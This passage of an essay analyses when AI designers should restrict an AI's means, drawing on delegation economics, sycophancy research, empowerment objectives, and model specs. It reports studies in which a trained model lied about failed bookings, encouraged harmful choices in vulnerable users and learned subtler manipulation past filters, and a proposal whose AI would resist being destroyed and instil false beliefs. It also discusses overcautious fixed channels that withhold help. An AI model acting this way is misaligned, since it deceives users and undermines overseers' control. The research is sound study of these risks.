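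Having an AI plan over a shorter period isn't a general solution, because some harmful influence serves the AI's objective immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away, though it later makes people trust the site less. This was one reason YouTube explored training its recommendations on longer-term results.

A designer who lets the AI choose the means instead of fixing them therefore removes the pull towards the channel, but still faces the question about Bob. The designer can't answer it by loosening restrictions or measuring satisfaction better.

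### Systems trained on approval

Language models trained on human approval offer some evidence about these incentives. The best-documented result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training models to improve users' wellbeing, takes this as a sign that short-term approval can work against people's longer-term interests. It also describes reports of users who became delusional while a chatbot kept affirming their account of events, even when they said they were frightened or unsure.

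It is less clear how much of this comes from training on approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards replies that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies that the model could already give. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 possible replies agree with a user's mistake. Training will make agreement more common if six of the ten highest-scoring replies agree, and less common if only two do.

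*Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026) argues that preference training is only a secondary cause of sycophancy, and that researchers have often repeated the usual explanation without testing it. This fits the earlier finding that a standard preference model had little effect on how often Claude gave disempowering replies. So a chatbot's flattery is not, by itself, good evidence that its developer optimised too hard for approval.

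Whatever its cause, sycophancy can change the people who use a model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* cites research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent, more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some users who noticed the flattery stopped chatting with the AI and kept it for practical tasks. One user described the opposite reaction: "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." The option to leave may therefore give the least protection to people who have few others to talk to.

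#### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained only for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on that feedback and repeated the process several times.

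The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and wanted support, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it played down the risks, because those who went ahead tended to give better ratings afterwards.
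- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme opinions.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. Their background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An evaluator who checked 50 random conversations would find one with a vulnerable user on average, and would have about a 36% chance of finding none.

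The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations helped more, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

This is strong evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation when some users reward it, but it doesn't show how often real users reward it. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and they say the setup in which users had good experiences after harmful choices was unrealistic. The model was small and is now old. It had no power over what users could do elsewhere, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn to make users' alternatives worse.

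### Today's models are not simple maximisers

Language models don't treat their instructions as a formula to maximise. If a developer told one to comfort people only by chatting, it would probably still tell a user with chest pains to call an ambulance, because it has learned from human writing what people usually mean by such an instruction. A designer who puts a fixed-means objective in a prompt today is more likely to get an AI that is too rigid, like the chemistry tutor that asked a question every time, than one that tries to isolate its users.

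This is a good reason not to read the story as a forecast. It is less reassuring about training, because a training score does work like a formula. Replies that score well become more likely, whether or not they are what the designer meant. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model lied about bookings although nobody told it to. The AI doesn't need to plan for this kind of thing to happen. If a company tests several versions of a companion AI and keeps the one people talk to longest, it may select a version that isolates users, even though nobody, including the AI, intended that.

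How much harm results depends on how heavily the developer trains the system. In the example of recommended content, total welfare rose from 18 to 20 before it fell to 14.1, and a lightly trained system might never reach the decline. The theorems describe where the process ends but give little indication of how soon the harm begins. A developer can find out by measuring the score and the users' overall welfare at several points in training. If welfare starts to fall while the score is still rising, the developer should stop training or change the objective.

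### Whether people in the story are better off

Many readers of *Friendship is Optimal* would accept the AI's offer. *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers split fairly evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that the story's world would be hell, "but it's better than our world today". People in the game don't age and are never seriously ill, and many of the first to enter it were dying.

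The people in the story also escape worse AIs. One programmer accidentally builds an AI that would have released a plague to force everyone's face into something like a smile, but Celest-A.I. destroys it. A forum post, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, calls most of the humans absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who experiments with building such minds, though its author would want tighter rules on consent.

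Both points are fair, but neither defends the restriction, because neither compares the game with what the same AI could have done without the restriction. With a free-means objective, it could have cured the dying, destroyed the rival AI and still offered ponies to anyone who wanted them. The loss might be small for many people, because a whole simulated world can provide so much. It is largest for those who refuse to upload. The last man on Earth never agrees, and the AI lets him die and then begins consuming the planet. A free-means AI would have had a reason to help him where he was.

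The satisfaction of people who did upload is also hard to interpret. Lars enjoys being a pony after the AI changes him to enjoy it, so his later approval is no more decisive than Bob's.

Other harms in the story have little to do with the restriction to friendship and ponies. Celest-A.I. breaks up inhabited planets because the beings on them don't meet its definition of a human. It would have had the same reason to do so if Hanna had simply told it to satisfy human values.

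## Restricting means to guard against a flawed AI

A designer may limit an AI's means because the AI, rather than its user, is likely to make a mistake. The AI's goal may differ from the one the designer intended, as with the model that learned to lie about bookings. Its judgement may be poor, as in the Turkish trial, where GPT-4 was right only about half the time. It may also misread people, like the AI that told a child to dig deeper into an answer the child already understood. A limit reduces the harm from any of these errors that would require a forbidden action, even if the designer doesn't know which error will occur.

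Anthropic gives a similar reason for the limits it places on Claude. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes the company's explanation that it prioritizes safety and keeps some absolute rules mainly because its efforts to give Claude good values may fail.

### Predictability and checking

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists advantages of clear rules. They make the model's actions easier to predict and violations easier to spot. They also make the model harder to manipulate, and they don't depend on its good sense.

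Checking whether an AI obeys a restriction can be much easier than checking whether it helps. Suppose a tutor is banned from giving full solutions. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen replies and find no full solution, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replies contain one. To find out whether the tutor helps students learn, researchers would need to run a trial and test all the students without AI. The trial would usually need nearly 500 students in each group to detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 in Turkey.

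But a tutor that answered every stuck student with another question would pass the reviewers' check. *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. Anthropic keeps absolute rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours and otherwise prefers broad principles.

### Choosing which actions to leave open

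Economists have a theory of how tight such limits should be. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work on delegation. A principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more about the situation but has somewhat different aims. The principal can't see the facts or pay the agent according to the decision, so it can only choose which actions to allow. A wider choice lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also lets it pursue its own aims further. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that if the two parties' aims are close enough, the principal does best to allow an unbroken range of actions.

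The standard example can describe a tutor. Let 0 stand for no help and 1 for a full solution. The right amount of help for a student is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The tutor knows this amount, but the designer doesn't. The tutor prefers to give *b* more than the right amount, perhaps because its developer trained it on students' approval. The loss is the square of the difference between the help a student gets and the right amount, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

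If the designer prescribes 0.5 for everyone, the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If the tutor is free to choose, every student gets *b* too much and the loss is *b*². (This assumes that the tutor can go above 1, for example by doing the next problem as well.) The designer could also forbid only amounts above 1 − *b*:

1. When the right amount is below 1 − 2*b*, the cap doesn't affect the tutor. It gives *b* too much, for a loss of *b*². This happens with a share 1 − 2*b* of students.
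2. The remaining share, 2*b*, all get exactly 1 − *b*. The right amounts for them run from 1 − 2*b* to 1, so the error is never more than *b* in either direction, and its square averages *b*²/3.
3. The average loss is therefore (1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3, which simplifies to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

This is the best cap because 1 − *b* is also the average right amount for the students it affects.

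| Excess help, *b* | Loss with help fixed at 0.5 | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a cap at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a small excess, prescribing one amount is nearly ten times as bad as the cap, while full freedom is only slightly worse than the cap. With an excess of 0.3, prescribing one amount beats full freedom, but the cap is much better than either. At 0.5, the tutor would give 0.5 even to a student who needs no help, so under the cap every student gets the same amount, and the cap is no better than prescribing that amount.

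Ruling out the worst actions is therefore usually better than prescribing one, unless the agent's aims are far from the intended ones. A ban on full solutions works like the cap. A rule that the tutor may only ask questions is closer to prescribing one amount, so justifying it requires a much more pessimistic view of the tutor.

### When the designer doesn't know the bias

The best cap depends on *b*, which few designers could measure. The formula gives the cost of guessing wrong.

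| True excess | Cap at 0.9 | Cap at 0.7 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.090 |

A designer who expects an excess of 0.1 when it is really 0.3 sets the cap too high, but still removes 30% of the loss from full freedom. Expecting 0.3 when the excess is really 0.1 leaves students worse off than having no cap. In this example a cap that is too loose never does worse than full freedom, so an unsure designer should lean towards a loose one. The designer still needs to know whether the tutor gives too much help or too little, because a cap can't correct a tutor that gives too little.

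The calculation also assumes that the designer knows how often students need each amount of help. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst possible situation. By that measure, no fixed limit beats full freedom when *b* is at most 0.5. Any limit that lets the agent respond to the facts leaves some situation in which the agent takes at least its full excess, so the worst loss is still at least *b*². When *b* is above 0.5, the best fixed rule is to prescribe 0.5 as the amount of help.

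Drawing the limit at random can do better. For *b* = 0.5, He and colleagues consider a rule that, with probability one third, allows only 0.25 and otherwise allows anything from 0.5 to 1. The worst average loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The best rule always offers one default action, forbids everything just above it, and sometimes also offers a higher range, with limits drawn at random. The gap above the default stops the agent from drifting upwards when little help is needed. By their formula, the best rule cuts the worst-case loss by a third when *b* is 0.5, by about 9% when it is 0.3 and by almost nothing when it is 0.1. It remains the best rule if the designer knows only the largest value *b* could take.

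For a tutor with a small bias, randomising would add complexity for almost no benefit. It would also make the tutor less predictable, so two students with the same difficulty could get different help. A designer with even rough records of what students need would probably do better using them to set a cap.

McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) prove in *Prior-Free Delegation* that prescribing a single action gives the best guarantee, even compared with random rules, in the extreme case where the least the agent would ever choose is at least as much as the most the principal would ever want. In the tutor example, this requires *b* to be at least 1.

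### An AI that may be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies the case of an AI that has no steady bias but is either entirely trustworthy or actively hostile, and the designer cannot tell which. The paper limits the information the AI receives instead of its actions.

In their model, a designer decides which patients should have a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and can give the AI an extra attribute, such as the timing of a patient's symptoms. The AI reports how the attribute relates to need, and the designer treats any group in which at least half the patients seem to need treatment. The AI can lie, but its report must be consistent with the known overall share.

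Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the attribute singles out 10% of patients. A hostile AI can get those 10% treated when none of them need it. It can't get the other 90% treated, because if half of them needed treatment, the overall share would be at least 45% rather than 30%. A trustworthy AI can get 10% treated correctly if the attribute picks out people in need. Widening the AI's influence therefore raises the best outcome and lowers the worst by equal amounts.

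This makes the best policy all or nothing. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should tell the AI nothing, and one who gives it less than half should use an attribute that singles out the full 30%.

The choice is less stark when need is more evenly balanced. If 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute divides all patients into groups of 40% and 60%, a hostile AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need it. The designer then treats 60% of patients, none of whom need it. Limiting the AI's influence to just under 20% of patients prevents this. With these numbers, that limit is best when the worst case has between a third and half of the weight.

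In an extension, the designer can also choose attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. If 30% of patients need treatment, the AI is then worth using as long as the worst case has less than about 71% of the weight. But at a weight of 60%, the AI would influence only about 8% of patients, and the average gain would be worth less than one correct treatment per 100 patients.

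Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI knows the truth and does as much damage as it can. A careless AI would do less damage, so a designer who weighted the worst case by the probability that the AI has any flaw would exclude the AI too readily. The model also covers only a single decision, and they leave partial alignment to future work. The most useful idea in the paper for other designers is to limit the share of cases in which the AI's advice can change the outcome.

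### Trusting an AI with some decisions

Giving an AI some decisions takes much less justification than giving it all of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs an AI's alignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the options available to it. The paper proves that a person should be willing to hand over every decision only under a very strict condition: learning exactly what the AI believed and valued would have to make her rank the options as it does.

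A narrower task requires less agreement. In one example, a person thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet on it at an unknown price. The AI will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. Its forecasts are far too cautious, because rain always follows a forecast of 60% and never follows one of 40%. She should let the AI decide whether to bet, whatever the price turns out to be. If the price is 50 cents for a dollar if it rains, the AI bets only when it will win. At 90 cents, the AI refuses even when it forecasts 60%, though she would accept if she knew that forecast. But without the AI, she would have refused too.

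Another example shows why reach matters. Alice can open three boxes, and Bob can open those three and two more. Each is equally likely to face any box they can open. They have the same beliefs and values, and they open a box only if its contents are worth at least zero on average. The three shared boxes are worth 2, 0 and 0 on average, counting the one they leave closed as 0. Bob's other two are worth 2.5 and 5. Alice can therefore expect 0.67 on her own and 1.9 if Bob acts for her, so she would gain from letting him act even if he kept 1 for himself.

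Limiting Bob to Alice's boxes would remove the whole advantage of using him. The same goes for limiting an AI to what its user can do, if its value lies in doing things the user can't. But a wider range of options can also be a reason for a restriction, since Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may have much worse options too.

The theorem assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds for neural networks, but argue that less transparent systems would only make the problem harder. A designer would still have to estimate an AI's accuracy, alignment and reach before using the method on a real system.

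### When the AI can change the situation

In the standard example, the tutor responds to what students need but can't affect it. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) shows that the best limit can be quite different when the agent influences the situation. A chief executive asks a manager to open a branch. The manager's effort affects how many customers it attracts, and the manager then chooses the number of staff. Both agree on the right number of staff for any number of customers, so under the standard theory the manager should have full freedom. But only the manager bears the burden of the effort. The best rule sets a minimum number of staff, because the manager then has to find customers to avoid running a large, empty branch. In other situations the best limit is a maximum, both a minimum and a maximum, or a ban on intermediate choices.

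A tutor could also change the situation without planning to. If it gives slightly too much help for a year, its students might come to need more. The designer would see more students reaching the cap and might raise it, even though the tutor had caused the extra need.

Limits can also discourage an agent from finding out the facts. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. In Ball and Gao's model, learning about the situation takes effort, and the agent has little reason to make that effort if it has little say in the decision. Often the best rule combines a cap with a ban on whatever the agent would choose if it knew nothing. For a tutor, this might mean forbidding stock replies such as "read the question again", so that it has to look at the student's work.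 The argument applies to an AI only if the AI has a reason to avoid looking, for example because its training penalises long reasoning.

### Limits on actions and limits in the goal

These results all concern limits on what the agent may do. Such limits work because the agent still chooses something fairly close to what the principal wants within them. A fixed-means objective, however, can increase the AI's bias, as in the companion AI example. Doubts about an AI are therefore a reason to restrict its actions, but not to give it a fixed-means objective.

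Companies also have to choose between forbidding actions and changing what they reward. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) argues that rules can replace rewards when results are hard to measure. He cites research on the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ sales staff directly if their performance was hard to evaluate. These employees earned fixed wages and could not sell other manufacturers' products, while independent agents worked entirely on commission and could sell for anyone.

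Rules are less reliable when they conflict with a strong reward. The US bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, although this was already illegal. Holmström reports that the bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

Delegation theory assumes that the agent can't exceed its limits. For an AI, this assumption is reasonable only if something other than the model enforces those limits, as in Pisan's programming tutor. It is much less safe for a rule that exists only in a prompt.

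## Choosing a free, optional, mixed or fixed channel

A designer with a good reason for a restriction still has to decide how tight to make it. The loosest form lets the AI help in any way except for a few forbidden actions. A tighter form sets a default channel that people can leave. A still tighter form uses a mix of channels, and the designer or the AI decides which one each person gets. The tightest form gives everyone the same fixed channel.

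Giving the AI more freedom in how it helps people also gives it more ways to be wrong, but those mistakes are easier to find because people complain about bad answers. When a restriction rules out useful help, people rarely complain, because they don't know they could have had it.

### Free means with some actions forbidden

This form works when the designer can name the dangerous actions and trusts the AI's judgement about the rest. For example, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which describes an earlier version of its rules, says that models should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb but may discuss any idea as long as they aren't causing significant harm.

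AI agents create a new kind of gap in such lists, because a model that is forbidden to do something can have another program do it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 Model Spec with the previous version and found a new instruction not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly.

Gaps and overly broad bans both cause errors near the edge of the rule, so reviewers should read the requests that the AI only just refused or only just accepted. A random sample of a thousand conversations may contain very few such requests.

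### A default channel with an exit

A default is a good choice when the channel is best for most people and the others can tell that they are exceptions. For example, a student who has already solved a problem and wants to compare methods knows that a hint is no use. The second condition fails for someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, because they don't know that they need a doctor.

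The designer has to decide how easily people can leave the channel. Mowshowitz describes two settings that OpenAI uses. Users can override what OpenAI calls user-level principles only by doing so explicitly, but context alone can override guidelines. For instance, a model might drop a default towards long explanations because a user keeps sending one-line messages.

People could also choose a channel in advance. In *Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that somebody else sets for them. They expect some people will want an AI that just follows instructions, and argue that others should be able to pick one that fosters their long-term development. For example, a student might choose a strict tutor in September and have to give a day's notice to turn the strictness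 off. The designer could ask students in December whether they were glad they had chosen it.

An exit fails if the people who need it can't use it, like the indebted refugees in Kalobeyei. It also fails if the people who most need the channel are the ones who leave, which may have happened with the "See Solution" button. The share of people who leave is therefore hard to interpret. If 2% leave, the rest may be content or may not know they can leave. To find out, the designer could show a clearer notice to a random half of users. If 15% of that half leave, many people in the other half stayed only because they hadn't noticed the exit. The designer should also follow up with the people who leave, since their results show whether leaving was a good idea.

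### A mix of channels

One kind of mix gives everyone some of each form of help, such as the combination of cash and food that self-control problems can justify. In another, the AI sorts people and gives each person the form that seems to suit them. Sorting makes sense when needs differ and the AI is better than people themselves at judging which form they need.

Sorting goes wrong when the AI puts people in the wrong group, or when people learn what to say to get the result they want. A user who finds out that mentioning chest pain always leads to a referral may stop mentioning it. The designer should count errors in each direction separately, because they rarely do equal harm. The designer should also watch for changes in what users report. If half as many users mention chest pain as a year ago, but local clinics see as many heart patients as before, some users are probably hiding it.

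### A fixed channel

One channel for everyone is reasonable if other kinds of help could do grave harm, nobody can reliably tell who would be harmed, and people can get the other help elsewhere. Even then, the designer should write the restriction as a limit on the AI's actions and let it tell people about help outside the channel. A legal assistant that may only fill in forms could still tell a tenant that a free advice centre opens on Tuesdays.

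A fixed channel tends to stay in place after the reason for it is gone. The AI may improve until the restriction does more harm than good, with no change in the designer's records. A fixed channel should therefore have a review date and a stated test for loosening it, like the test for the health assistant described later.

### Options as the goal

An empowerment objective is the closest thing in AI to giving cash, because it adds to what people can do and leaves the choice to them. The purest form doesn't require the AI to know what the person wants, so the AI can't be wrong about that.

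Empowerment is usually measured in bits, by how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If someone can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, their empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. If all their actions lead to the same outcome, it is zero. If the results are partly random, it is in between. The original measure, from 2005, uses the greatest influence a person could have, while a later version, effective empowerment, uses the influence of the actions they tend to choose.

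#### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train a coding assistant. Their reasoning is that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and then stop. They trained it as follows:

1. Take an existing program and cut it off at a random point.
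2. Have a language model estimate how likely each following piece of the program was.
3. Multiply these probabilities together until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the text up to that point and no further.

Suppose the threshold is 6% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%. The running products are 90%, 72%, 36% and 3.6%, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

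Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could make only short suggestions. Of these programmers, 78% said they preferred the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the method nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems compared with a more ordinary way of training on the same programs.

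This is fairly good evidence that people like an assistant that stops before it has to guess. But the user study measured only which assistant people preferred and what code they kept, and all the problems came from competitive programming. The method also uses unpredictability as a stand-in for importance, but an odd variable name is hard to predict without being a decision the programmer needs to make personally. A programmer who would happily have accepted the whole function gets only its predictable part.

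#### Useless options

An AI that counts options has a reason to provide useless ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this with a person who has three turns and might want any one of four things.

In one version, the AI blocks all four things but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. On each turn they can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, which is 9 bits. In the other version, the switches don't work but the person can get whichever of the four things they want. They can get one thing on one of three turns, or nothing, which makes 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximises empowerment therefore gives them the switches. Cash doesn't have this problem, because a household's money isn't worth more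 to it when the shops stock more things it doesn't want.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a measure that counts goals instead. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the chance that they would achieve it if they tried, with a small deduction for delay. It then squares these chances and adds them up. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, so someone certain to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of power. The board of switches adds nothing to the person's power because it doesn't help with any goal.

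The measure can also allow for people's mistakes. Suppose a person is seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. If the AI offers *k* options, they pick the one they want with probability 7/(*k* + 6).

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Sum of squared chances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 1.81 |
| 6 | 58% | 2.04 |
| 20 | 27% | 1.45 |

The AI would offer this person six options, whereas an AI using the original measure would offer as many as it could.

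But someone has to decide which goals to count and model how people pursue them, which brings back some of the guesswork that empowerment was supposed to avoid. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate list of goals could lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, don't claim that any measure they study is a safe objective on its own.

#### People the AI is not helping

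Giving one person more control can leave others with less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated five-by-five grids. A user and a bystander walked towards targets, and an assistant that worked only for the user could move boxes out of the way or into it. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and counted those in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

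| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander therefore lost power in 27% to 96% of layouts, but the worst figures came from assistants that tried to work out the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, and that freezing the bystander effectively stopped them. The empowerment-maximising assistants expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to freeze it.

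Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user's target never appeared there.

The experiment is a better argument against objectives that count only one person than against empowerment in particular. It can't show how often real assistants would harm bystanders, because the worlds were tiny and the people were simulated. The percentages also don't measure how much power the bystanders lost.

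In 106 layouts where the assistant had been doing harm, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. The bystander gained power in 52% of these layouts and saw no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer targets.

Heitzig and Potham would not simply add people's power together. If person *h* has *I_h* bits of power, their score for a group is:

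*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI_h*)

The number *ξ* sets how strongly the AI's objective penalizes inequality. At *ξ* = 1, two people with 3 bits each score 2, while one with 5 bits and one with 1 bit score 0.9, though both pairs total 6 bits. A higher *ξ* gives more protection to whoever has least. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and one person loses it. At *ξ* = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for that, and at *ξ* = 3, no gains to seven others can. The paper acknowledges that this may seem extreme. The choice of *ξ* is a moral one that no experiment could settle.

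Heitzig and Potham also work out how such an AI would probably behave in simple models. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask for one confirmation before obeying. It would often let people pause it, but would usually stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of the whole approach, and the AI's resistance to being destroyed is a good reason to test the approach before anyone uses it.

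#### Why empowerment is also a channel

An AI with an empowerment objective counts a benefit only if it increases what people can do. Someone too tired to choose a hotel may want the AI to book a decent one, but offering a list of six would score higher. Comforting a grieving person would count only if it left them able to do more. In the notation used earlier, the AI maximises *W_c*, with options as the channel *c*.

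Like cash, this is a wide channel, and many people would lose little by it. The people least able to use options, such as small children and the very ill, would lose the most. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones they seem to have. That would reduce the loss, but the AI could again be wrong about what people want.

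### What the published rules leave to judgement

OpenAI has explicitly rejected the broadest free-means objective. *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October 2026 revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but not one that its models should pursue on their own. The models follow a chain of command, even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

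Within an authorised task, OpenAI leaves much more to the model's judgement. The October 2026 revision warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, if a user may later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them think it over, but it must not treat its own prediction "as a decision the user has already made". In effect, reflection is the default, but the user can opt out. OpenAI wants the model to treat instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself the same way. By that reasoning, a hints-only tutor that saw a student making no progress should consider what the developer would want, but should not assume it has permission to give the answer.

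Users cannot opt out of some rules. Only OpenAI can set the highest level of rules, and Mowshowitz found the company's red lines unchanged. A new section requires models to support human oversight, including correction and shutdown. OpenAI loosened other rules. It moved a principle about controlling side effects down to the level that users can override, a change Mowshowitz regrets. It also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. Newsroom America also reports new defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms.

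Apart from its few absolute rules, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than OpenAI's document does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the two have become more different. OpenAI's levels make it easier to tell what a user is allowed to change. Anthropic's approach should handle unforeseen cases better if the model's judgement is good, but that is harder to check.

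Neither document is enough to show how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges, in a line KIberblick quotes, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An assessor should therefore test the deployed model on cases where the principles conflict.

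### Auditing a health assistant

Suppose a health assistant may only refer people to clinicians, not answer their questions, and 1,000 people use it in one month. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | People | Gain each from a referral | Gain each from a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off seeing a clinician | 600 | 10 | 2 |
| Better off with a direct answer | 300 | 3 | 8 |
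| Harmed by a direct answer | 100 | 5 | −30 |

Referring everyone produces a total gain of 7,400, and answering everyone produces only 600, so referral is clearly the better choice if the designer must pick one. An assistant that always chose correctly between the two would reach 8,900. Restricting it to referral therefore reduces the total gain by at most 1,500, all of it lost by the 300 people who needed only an answer.

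No real assistant would sort people perfectly. Suppose a free assistant makes the right choice for 90% of the people in each of the first two groups:

1. Of the 600, it refers 540 and answers 60, for a gain of 5,520.
2. Of the 300, it answers 270 and refers 30, for a gain of 2,250.
3. These add up to 7,770, so the assistant can afford a loss of up to 370 on the other 100 people and still match the referral rule.
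4. If it spots a share *p* of those 100 and refers them, their total gain is 3,500*p* − 3,000. This is at least −370 when *p* is about 75% or more.

The free assistant is therefore better only if it spots at least three quarters of the people whom a direct answer would harm. Each person it misses is 35 points worse off than with a referral, which cancels out the benefit of answering seven people who needed only an answer. An average accuracy score would hide this, because these people are only a tenth of users.

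#### Trying the looser forms

The designer has options besides referring everyone and allowing full freedom. The next table compares some of them by how many people in each group get a direct answer.

| Rule | Of the 300 who need only an answer | Of the 600 who need a clinician | Of the 100 an answer would harm | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,400 |
| Refer by default, answer on request | 150 | 30 | 10 | 7,560 |
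| The same, but more of the 100 ask | 150 | 30 | 20 | 7,210 |
| Answer only when very confident | 200 | 20 | 3 | 8,135 |
| Free, spots 60% of the 100 | 270 | 60 | 40 | 6,870 |
| Free, spots 90% of the 100 | 270 | 60 | 10 | 7,920 |

The exit option helps only if the right people use it. If ten more people from the dangerous group use it, it does more harm than good, and these people may not know they are in danger. With these numbers, the best rule is to answer only when very confident. This rule helps fewer of the 300 than full freedom does, but it leads to far fewer dangerous mistakes.

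#### Finding the loss to the 300

The assistant's records would list 1,000 completed referrals but, like the tutor's logs, would not show that 300 people gained 3 when they could have gained 8. Somebody would probably have reported a harmful answer from the assistant, but people seldom report an afternoon wasted in a waiting room.

Unnecessary referrals can also harm other patients. If 300 unnecessary appointments delay treatment for the 600 patients who need a clinician, and the delay lowers each of these patients' gain from 10 to 9, the total gain falls by another 600.

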